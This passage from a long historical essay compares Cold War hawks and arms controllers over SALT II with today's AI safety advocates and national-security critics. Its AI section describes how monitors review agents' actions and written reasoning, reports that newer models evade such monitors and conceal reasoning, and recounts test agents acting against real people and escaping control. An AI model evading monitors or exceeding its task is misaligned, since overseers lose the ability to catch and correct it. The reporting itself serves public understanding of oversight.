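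His account of why the hawks went public fits the dates well. Rostow himself said they had failed within the Democratic Party, and the CPD's attacks sharpened after Carter passed over its candidates. The suggestion that the hawks did not believe their own warnings is much weaker. Nitze exaggerated the danger, but he seems to have been sincere. He told Vance and Brown the same things about Soviet missiles in private that he told audiences in Chicago, and he repeated them in letters and in notes to himself.

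The committee's leaders disagreed about what the danger was. Pipes wrote that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Rostow said in 1986 that "the Soviet Union is not building these weapons to use them" and that its leaders feared nuclear war as much as anyone. He thought they wanted superiority to frighten other countries into giving way. Pipes and Rostow could work together on the committee because both beliefs led to the same demands for more American weapons and the rejection of SALT II as Carter had negotiated it.

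## Did the hawks displace the arms controllers, or did events?

By early 1981 SALT II had no prospect of ratification, military spending was rising, and CPD members were moving into the government. Historians disagree about why. Anne Cahn's *Killing Detente* (1998) and Sanders's *Peddlers of Crisis* attribute this mainly to the hawks, arguing that they turned Washington against détente by exaggerating the Soviet threat. Zbigniew Brzezinski blamed Moscow. He used to say that SALT was "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the desert where Soviet advisers and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia in 1978.

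Other writers point to American domestic politics and Carter's decisions. They include Dan Caldwell, in *The Dynamics of Domestic Politics and Arms Control* (1991), and Aaron Donaghy, in *The Second Cold War* (2021). Platt, in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982), thought most accounts overlooked how badly the Carter administration had handled Congress.

These explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different timetables. If the hawks' campaign caused the change, most of it should have come after November 1976, when the CPD went public. If Soviet conduct caused it, opinion should have shifted sharply after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in late 1975 and again after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. If Carter's management was to blame, the treaty should have lost support between 1977 and 1979 whatever the Soviet Union was doing.

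### Opinion on defence spending

Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large academic poll, regularly asked Americans whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence. They usually worked in the spring, and the survey did not run in 1979 or 1981. The figures below are percentages from Smith (1999), *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998*.

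| Year | Too little | Too much | Difference | Main events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 12.1 | 40.5 | −28.4 | |
| 1974 | 17.9 | 33.6 | −15.7 | War in the Middle East |
| 1975 | 17.8 | 32.9 | −15.1 | Vladivostok agreement |
| 1976 | 26.2 | 28.8 | −2.6 | Fall of Saigon; Cuban troops in Angola |
| 1977 | 25.7 | 24.8 | +0.9 | Team B reports; the CPD goes public |
| 1978 | 29.8 | 22.9 | +6.9 | First full year of the CPD's campaign |
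| 1980 | 60.9 | 12.0 | +48.9 | SALT II signed; hostages in Iran; Afghanistan |
| 1982 | 31.2 | 31.6 | −0.4 | Reagan takes office; recession |

The balance of opinion moved 26 points towards higher spending before Team B first met. It moved less than 10 points over the next two years, when Team B's conclusions leaked and the CPD began its campaign, and then 42 points between 1978 and 1980. Most of that last shift probably came after the spring of 1979. Between 1978 and that spring, the share who wanted the United States to be militarily stronger than the Soviet Union rose from 52 to 57 per cent in one series of polls and fell from 46 to 42 per cent in another.

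Americans' feelings about the Soviet Union followed a similar course. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* (Smith, 1983) shows that the share with an unfavourable view rose from 36 per cent in March 1975 to 58 per cent in June 1976. It fell to just under half in 1977 and 1979, then reached 73 per cent in January 1980. The June 1976 figure comes from a different pollster, so some of the first rise may reflect a change in method.

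The most direct test of the CPD's message is a Roper Organization question about Soviet aims. In June 1978, 23 per cent of Americans said that the Soviet Union sought global domination and would risk a major war to get it. In the autumn of 1979, after the CPD's busiest year of publishing, the figure was 18 per cent. By February 1980 it had more than doubled, to 39 per cent. The share who thought the United States was behind in nuclear arms rose only slightly during the campaign, from 28 per cent in November 1977 to 31 per cent in January 1979. It reached 43 per cent in the autumn of 1980.

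This is weak evidence that the CPD converted the public. Hawks may still have influenced opinion, because Jackson, Schlesinger and Nitze had been attacking détente well before the CPD existed, and Reagan made it an issue in the 1976 primaries. The early rise also had a cause that none of the main explanations stresses. Opposition to the Vietnam War had pushed support for military spending unusually low, so some recovery was likely as the war receded.

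The hawks could not keep their 1980 majority either. In January 1981, a week after Reagan took office, Gallup found that 51 per cent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defence. By November 1982 only 16 per cent thought so, although CPD members now held senior posts. Many people presumably felt that Reagan's budgets had given them what they wanted, but 41 per cent now said the country was spending too much. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* also found important disparities between public opinion and Reagan's policies on defence spending and arms control.

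### Opinion on SALT II

Support for the treaty itself fell earlier. Roper asked whether the Senate should vote for it, and Smith's 1983 article gives these percentages.

| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 1978 | 42 | 20 |
| January 1979 | 40 | 21 |
| April–May 1979 | 33 | 24 |
| July 1979 | 31 | 29 |
| September 1979 | 30 | 39 |
| October–November 1979 | 30 | 35 |
| January 1980 | 22 | 42 |
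| November 1980 | 26 | 36 |

The treaty's lead in the polls had shrunk from 22 points to 2 by July 1979, before any of that year's crises with the Soviet Union. This is the best polling evidence for the hawks' influence, because they were publishing and testifying against the treaty throughout those months. But it is not conclusive, since the United States had just lost the listening posts it used to monitor Soviet missile tests in the Iranian revolution, which gave people a new reason to doubt that Soviet compliance with the treaty could be verified.

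Between July and September, opponents overtook supporters. Smith attributes this to publicity about opposition in the Senate and to the uproar over a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. American politicians did more than Moscow to cause that uproar. The brigade had been in Cuba since the early 1960s, but American intelligence had lost track of it. The crisis began when Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and faced a hard re-election fight in Idaho, announced the brigade's presence on 30 August. Carter then called the situation unacceptable but later had to let it stand.

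Few people held firm views on the treaty. Platt cites a January 1979 poll in which a substantial majority did not know which countries were in the talks. Throughout the period, large majorities supported limiting nuclear weapons in principle, and 84 per cent still called an agreement vital in November 1980, just after Reagan's election. The hawks and their allies defeated the treaty but did not persuade Americans to give up on arms control.

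### The Senate before and after Afghanistan

Before the negotiators had finished, Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II* counted about 40 senators in favour and at least 20 firmly against, when the treaty would need 67 votes. By late October 1979 the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, had announced his support, but a Senate source told the Washington Star that the floor vote was "too close to call" (*SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*). On 9 November the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, less than the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate.

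These reports fit Rowny's recollection of about 55 supporters. Mohr reported in The New York Times (*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, 1980) that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. After the invasion, people in Washington widely agreed that the Senate would reject the treaty if it voted early in 1980.

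The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan therefore ended the chances of a treaty that was already in serious trouble. The Senate never voted, so we can't know how good those chances had been. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported on 2 December that the Iranian crisis and a crowded calendar would probably delay the debate. According to Southerland's *Delay on SALT*, Carter then hoped for a debate early in 1980 and a vote in early spring. If Rowny was right, Carter had about three months to find a dozen more votes.

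In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) replied to 19 senators who had written to him about the treaty. He noted their concerns about its terms and the shift in the military balance, and welcomed their praise for his new defence programme. The CPD had been raising the same concerns for three years. The hawks did not need to convert the public if they could persuade a dozen or so senators, so their influence may have been much greater in the Senate than in the polls. But Brown's annual reports also described the Soviet buildup, and a senator could have become worried by reading those.

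### Carter's budgets and the MX

Carter had promised in 1976 to trim the defence budget. He changed course before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although he is often said to have done so afterwards.

- **May 1977:** The United States and its NATO allies agree to aim for 3 per cent annual growth in defence spending after inflation.
- **8 June 1979:** Carter approves full-scale development of the MX missile, ten days before he signs SALT II.
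- **7 September 1979:** He announces a plan to move the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah.
- **12 December 1979:** He proposes a five-year defence programme with average growth of more than 4.5 per cent a year after inflation.

Soviet troops seized Kabul on 27 December, so the invasion cannot have caused any of these decisions. Spending had begun to rise in 1977, partly because of appropriations that Congress passed in 1976, before the CPD launched.

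Kreps, Saunders and Schultz offer one explanation for the decisions of 1979 in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). They argue that a dovish president can get an arms treaty ratified but has to concede more than a hawkish one, because doves have less credibility when they argue for arms reductions. The MX and the five-year programme look like some of those concessions, which would mean the hawks got new weapons out of a treaty they went on to block.

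The administration denied that the weapons were a concession. In a spring 1979 speech quoted in the Office of the Historian's *119. Editorial Note*, the speaker said that without SALT, all the planned increases would still be needed, and "many more". This was convenient to tell senators, but it may also have been true. Soviet SS-18s were entering service, and the Pentagon had been working on a successor to the Minuteman since before Carter took office.

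### How Carter handled the treaty

Platt blames the administration's mistakes before June 1979 for much of what followed. Late in 1977 it decided to present SALT II as a modest step towards a better agreement, which it thought was the easiest case to make. The approach drew attention to the treaty's faults and disappointed senators such as George McGovern and William Proxmire, who wanted deeper cuts. Carter, Brown and the military chiefs were to save their main effort until after the signing, so for two years the treaty's opponents did most of the talking.

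Platt also describes how the administration lost individual senators. John Glenn, who cared most about verification, asked in November 1977 for a simple table showing how well the United States could monitor each type of weapon. He got it the following June, from a middle-ranking official whose colleagues disputed some of the figures. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had voted for the Panama Canal treaties at some political risk. Carter then campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978, and in 1979 the administration turned down Baker's offer to act as an "honest broker" with undecided senators. Both men came to oppose SALT II, though Baker was planning to run for president and might have opposed the treaty anyway.

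The most damaging mistake was probably delay. Ford had left Carter the outline agreed at Vladivostok, and Caldwell thinks Carter should have finished the treaty quickly and presented it to the Senate as Nixon's. Instead, Carter first proposed deep cuts, which Moscow rejected in March 1977. That October he said a treaty might be only weeks away, but it took another twenty months. Brzezinski said in 1981 that the Senate would "probably" have approved SALT II if the negotiators had finished it eight to twelve months earlier.

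That would have put the signing in the second half of 1978, when Roper found twice as many people for the treaty as against it. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the hawks' influence. Carter based the March 1977 proposal partly on Henry Jackson's recommendations, hoping to win him over. When the administration later settled for less, Jackson and the CPD condemned the result for falling short of that proposal. In this case Carter's mistake was trying to satisfy people who were unlikely to support him.

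Domestic opposition had also limited arms control long before the CPD. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, points out that Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963 because he could not win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff and did not think the Senate would ratify a full ban without their support. Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on MIRVs in SALT I, partly because the Pentagon opposed one. The arms controllers whom the hawks defeated in 1979 had never been as dominant as either side's account suggests.

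### The wording of the estimates

Team B could also have changed policy from inside the government by changing the National Intelligence Estimates. Their wording did become harsher, but much of that change came before Team B. In its own annex, Team B traced the hardening through the early 1970s, and in December 1976 the panel acknowledged that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years.

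The 1974 estimate stressed the risk of retaliation, but the 1976 estimate said Moscow was striving for forces that would leave it better placed than the United States after a war. The timing of this change is consistent with Team B's influence, but also with a response to the SS-18 and the other new missiles, which entered service in the same two years.

Malcolm Wallop, who supported Team B, described the same gradual movement in his separate views for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. By 1978, he wrote, the estimators allowed that Moscow might be seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war but could not be sure of success. He noted that dissenting agencies, once confined to footnotes, could now set out their views alongside the main text, and he attributed this to "the pressure of events". He also complained that the 1976 estimate mentioned Soviet thinking about winning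 wars but still measured both countries' forces by the standard of mutual assured destruction. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the press report of a 180-degree turn, which the committee rejected.

The shift did not continue after Team B disbanded, since the 1979 estimate returned to the language of parity and mutual deterrence. The B Teams' influence is clearest in the estimate of how accurate the first Soviet MIRVed missiles were.

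Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the change had been larger in Washington as a whole. In February 1978 he wrote that the panel's belief in a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". One of his two examples was Harold Brown's annual report, in which Brown called the Soviet effort highly dynamic. But Brown also wrote that he was puzzled why the Soviets were pushing so hard, so he had not adopted Team B's explanation.

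Moynihan's other example was a paper by Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, which the State Department had promptly endorsed. Aspin warned that if the Senate rejected SALT II, the United States would enter a race in which it was already behind. He used the hawks' description of the balance to argue for the treaty. Officials had come to accept much of what the hawks said about Soviet weapons while still disagreeing about what to do.

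### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Timing can rule out some claims, such as the idea that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan caused Carter's rearmament, but too much happened at once in 1979 for dates alone to settle the rest. Successive drafts of the 1976 estimate would show which sentences the agencies changed after facing Team B in November, and whether new evidence had arrived by then. The memoranda behind the MX decision would show whether Carter's advisers were responding to the Soviet arsenal or trying to win votes in the Senate. For the SALT II treaty, the best evidence would be what undecided senators told their staffs in the autumn of 1979, before the invasion gave them a publicly acceptable reason to oppose it.

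No equivalent of the CPD led a campaign in Western Europe, yet governments there accepted the 3 per cent target for defence spending growth in 1977. That October Helmut Schmidt, West Germany's Social Democratic chancellor, warned publicly that SALT would leave Europe exposed to other Soviet weapons, which officials increasingly took to mean the SS-20. On 12 December 1979 NATO agreed to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering talks to limit them. The comparison is imperfect because Washington had pressed its allies on spending, but it suggests that Soviet deployments would have strengthened the case for rearmament without Team B or the CPD.

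On present evidence, events explain most of the change in public opinion. The hawks probably mattered more in the Senate, where they helped to increase the concessions needed to win votes for the SALT II treaty and to keep its support below the required 67 votes. Carter's delays left the treaty vulnerable to both the hawks and events.

### What the hawks did not displace

The arms controllers lost SALT II and most of their posts, but their policies lasted longer. Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, yet both countries kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). The Joint Chiefs had reason to prefer keeping the limits, because the Soviet Union could have added warheads to its large missiles faster than the United States could respond.

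Reagan also faced a mass movement of a kind the arms controllers had never had. The freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. James Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), shows that officials took it seriously. In April 1982 the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told Reagan he needed a dramatic proposal to "reverse the momentum of the peace movement". On 9 May Reagan proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. Congress was not satisfied and rejected his plan for basing the MX missile, and in December the House voted to cut the money for producing the missile.

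Reagan responded in January 1983 by appointing a commission under Brent Scowcroft, which reported in April. Besides playing down the danger to American silos, it recommended 100 MX missiles, a small mobile missile with a single warhead, and further arms reductions. The small missile followed the arms controllers' logic, because an attacker would have trouble finding it and could destroy only one warhead by hitting it. The MX went against that logic, because it carried ten accurate warheads and the commission wanted to put it in existing silos. The commission argued that the MX would deter Moscow in the short term and encourage the Soviets to move away from their own large silo-based missiles. Enough Democrats accepted this bargain for Congress to fund a smaller MX force, in return for what Cameron calls mostly cosmetic changes to Reagan's negotiating position.

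In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty abolishing all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, which cut long-range forces and limited each country to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Measured by treaties, arms control achieved more in those four years than in the 1970s.

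Cameron argues that it survived by serving American advantage. In his account, Nitze's 1976 article helped to narrow the meaning of "strategic stability". Schelling had used the term to mean that neither side could gain by striking first, but Nitze's readers came to take it to mean the safety of American silos, which held only about a quarter of American warheads. The Reagan administration then used the term to justify deep cuts in Soviet heavy missiles while placing few limits on its own new weapons. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had discovered "a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

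The terms of START I largely bear Cameron out. Moscow had to halve its SS-18 force, from 308 missiles to 154. It gave up its demand for new limits on missile defence and got only a loose, unverified ceiling on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. A B-52 bomber that could carry 20 cruise missiles counted as carrying 10, and a bomber armed only with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Soviet analysts calculated that these rules would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the American aim to Reagan in private: "We want to affect their force structure."

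The treaty nevertheless did some of what the arms controllers had wanted. Under their theory of crisis stability, halving the SS-18 force made a first strike less tempting. Moscow also won the right to keep mobile missiles, which were more likely to survive an attack, though with restrictions that made them easier to find. Cameron objects that the treaty applied the theory unevenly. It did little to restrain accurate American submarine missiles, which threatened a still mostly land-based Soviet force.

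Gorbachev knew how lopsided the deal was, and complained that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He badly needed to save money and, by the end, to get Western aid. But he had also told the Politburo in May 1987 that the Soviet Union was safe as long as it could answer an attack with unacceptable damage, and that counting rifle against rifle would ruin any hope of building socialism. McGeorge Bundy had made much the same argument in 1969.

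## AI safety advocates and their national-security critics

In the 1980s, American hawks and arms controllers at least agreed on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but experts today disagree about what advanced AI would do, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. The AI safety network consists of the researchers, institutes, funders and advocates who believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe and need special precautions. Some of its most influential critics are AI security hawks, the experts and officials who put winning the AI competition with China ahead of most other goals for AI. The hawks usually accept that AI will be enormously powerful, which is why they do not want the United States to slow down.

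### Why researchers fear losing control

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers and actions score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to predict what the system will do in an untested situation. A system that behaves well in training may have learned the aim its makers intended or a different aim that happened to earn the same scores, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour until circumstances change.

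The difference matters more for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Money, computer access and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, so an agent with a slightly wrong goal could have a reason to evade its supervisors. If the agent were much more capable than its supervisors, they might never be able to correct it. Researchers call the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals "alignment". The safety network's main complaint is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people before anyone has solved this problem.

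In the meantime, developers rely on monitoring their agents, usually by having one AI model review another's actions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring work were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Newer models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and were better at controlling what their written reasoning showed when asked to.

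Suppose one monitor reads an agent's actions and another reads its written reasoning. If each catches 80 per cent of harmful attempts and they miss independently, 4 per cent of attempts get past both. If the second monitor catches only 20 per cent because the agent writes out less of its reasoning, 16 per cent get past both. The institute found no other method that could yet fully replace visible reasoning.

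It also found that recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. But the researchers had told those models to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, so the test measured ability and is little evidence of whether a model would try to escape unprompted. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on that question, describing an incident in which agents taking a hacking test used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond the task they had been set. This happened in a small number of runs, and the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened security.

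In May, the institute had forecast the decline in monitoring in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews. The forecast came true within seven months and deserves some credit, although the same institute made it and checked it.

The case is weakest where it moves from incidents like these to an irreversible disaster. People noticed the misbehaving agents and stopped them. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while forecasters with good records on other subjects put it at about 0.4 per cent. Both exercises predate today's agents, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Still, even the lowest estimate is a 1 in 250 chance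 of killing everyone, and no regulator would approve an airliner with that risk of crashing.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the network worries about the wrong things. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments draft plans for hypothetical future systems while protections against surveillance and unfair treatment at work fall behind. The criticism is fair in that attention is limited, but AI agents already act on the internet, so monitoring them is no longer planning for a hypothetical system.

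### How the network reached governments

The network began with a few small institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute started in the United States in 2014. Most of their early work was theoretical, and few officials read it.

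Much of the later money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, was another large donor. Open Philanthropy also funded people who understood Washington. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research arm. It supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in congressional offices and federal agencies.

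Politico reported in autumn 2023 that Horizon fellows were working for senators drafting AI laws, and described the arrangement as a billionaire's network taking over AI policy. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to think. That may well be true, but a funder that chooses whom to train can influence an office without giving instructions. Congress also had very few AI specialists of its own, so the fellows provided expertise it needed.

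ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave all these people a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company did. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

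Governments responded quickly. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce and held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and about its safety tests. According to Politico, the RAND Corporation helped draft the order. Matheny was by then RAND's president, and RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

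The US government also created an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. According to NIST, the institute's early work included a test of a model, done jointly with the British institute before the model's release, and a meeting in San Francisco of an international group of such institutes.

The network was less united than it looked from outside. *AI Risks*, an essay from autumn 2023, described the public warnings as battles among deeply divided factions, some worried about the distant future, some about present abuses and some about revenue or national security. Within the network, some people wanted AI development to stop, while others worked for the companies developing it. Almost everything the network won was voluntary or depended on executive action. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on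 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The case for staying ahead of China

The hawks had their own programme before most politicians had heard of AI safety. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its final report, published in March 2021, opened by warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners thought China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. They wanted the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026, and a lead of at least two generations in making computer chips.

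Their reasoning does not depend on any particular weapon, because the same AI model can look for flaws in an enemy's software, sort intelligence, steer drones and help design new materials. It can also raise the output of the economy that pays for the armed forces. If AI systems also do more of the work of building their successors, a small lead could grow into a large one, and a country that fell behind might then be unable to catch up by spending more.

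The hawks add that China will not wait, and that American precautions it does not match can make the world less safe. In 2017 its government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its military writers expect AI to change how wars are fought. If American developers stopped for six months, the hawks argue, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The most capable systems might then come from a one-party state whose courts, press and voters cannot hold developers accountable for their mistakes.

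The national-security critics also argue that a developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release that looks dangerous, but one with a rival close behind can't. This argument ought to appeal to the safety network, and it is sound but incomplete. Somebody must decide at some point that the lead is large enough to slow down, and a policy of always widening the lead rules out that decision.

The commissioners had safety concerns too. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, mostly because they did not expect Russia or China to comply with one, but they asked for much better testing of military AI. They also proposed that the United States declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to make the same declaration.

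Vice President J. D. Vance was much more dismissive in Paris in February 2025, at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He mostly argued that regulation, especially European regulation, would strangle a new industry and protect its largest companies. He warned against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments but said fairly little about China, although people often cite the speech as the moment the hawks took over.

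The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "winning the race" in its title, is a better guide to what the hawks wanted. It called for faster construction of data centres and power plants, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and tighter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. But the plan also acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes models hard to rely on where lives are at stake. It proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of whether models could help someone build weapons or attack computer networks, most of which the safety network had been requesting for years.

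The Committee on the Present Danger: China, which revived the old committee's name, seems to have treated AI as a side issue at most. Brian Kennedy, Frank Gaffney and others launched it in March 2019, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was a prominent member. Its founding statement called Communist China an existential threat and listed the country's military buildup, political and information warfare, cyberattacks and economic warfare, but not AI. The committee put much of its effort into keeping Chinese companies out of American capital markets. The people who made AI central to American policy on China came mainly from Schmidt's commission, the technology companies and research institutes such as Matheny's.

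### The American institute under three names

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the centre's duties now focused more on national security. It was to work with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies on testing, look for weaknesses in American and foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, in the words of a copy of its web page kept by Longterm Wiki.

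MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, saw the American centre as continuing its old mission under a new name. That was a reasonable reading in 2025, because the centre was still testing models. Four months before the American change, Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name without closing the institute. In late 2026, it is harder to say that the American centre is continuing its old mission.

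By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had decided that the government should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its director was hired and fired within days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. In August Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular models performed. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

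Some critics fear that findings that embarrass the industry will now disappear. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre still does some work in public, and on 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft advice on measuring how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Advice on method is useful to other testers, but nobody can learn from it how a given model performed.

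None of this looks like a clear victory for the hawks. A government that feared Chinese AI above all would want a strong laboratory to test it, and $10 million is too little to fund one. OpenAI, which does not oppose fast development, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Alarming events have brought some safety measures back in weaker forms. In August the White House finished a voluntary scheme for testing how well AI models can hack, weeks after agents had escaped control and breached companies (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials had still not published the scheme the following month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). At the end of September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino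 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply. Trump promised at the same time to keep America's lead over China (IANS 2026, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most open conflict between the government and part of the safety network has been over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety. The company also wanted military customers. It signed the $200 million contract in July 2025 and relaxed its usual terms for national-security work, but it kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

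Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's AI model, Claude, a significant risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

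Hegseth's argument has some force. An elected government decides how its armed forces may lawfully fight, and a commander needs to know that a tool won't stop working because its maker disapproves of the mission. But the Pentagon could have met that need by buying from another supplier. Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. When the government worries about supply-chain risk, it is more often about suppliers that might be secretly working for a foreign power.

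Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

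On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News (2026), *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her point is strong, because a supplier that states its limits in the contract is behaving quite differently from a saboteur.

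The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but the judges disagreed about how much evidence the Pentagon had. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

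Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon matters to the AI safety network for a practical reason: a company prominent in the network lost access to a large part of the government within ten days of saying no. The dispute doesn't test the network's main fear, that people will lose control of AI, because Anthropic's two prohibitions concern what people may do with it. A judge could side with the Pentagon and still think that fear justified.

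### People in both camps

The two groups overlap. Matheny sat on Schmidt's commission while running an institute that the safety network's largest funder had paid for. Amodei has argued for strict controls on selling chips to China, partly because he thinks a longer American lead would leave more time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published a series of essays in June 2024 arguing both that AI might escape control and that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did.

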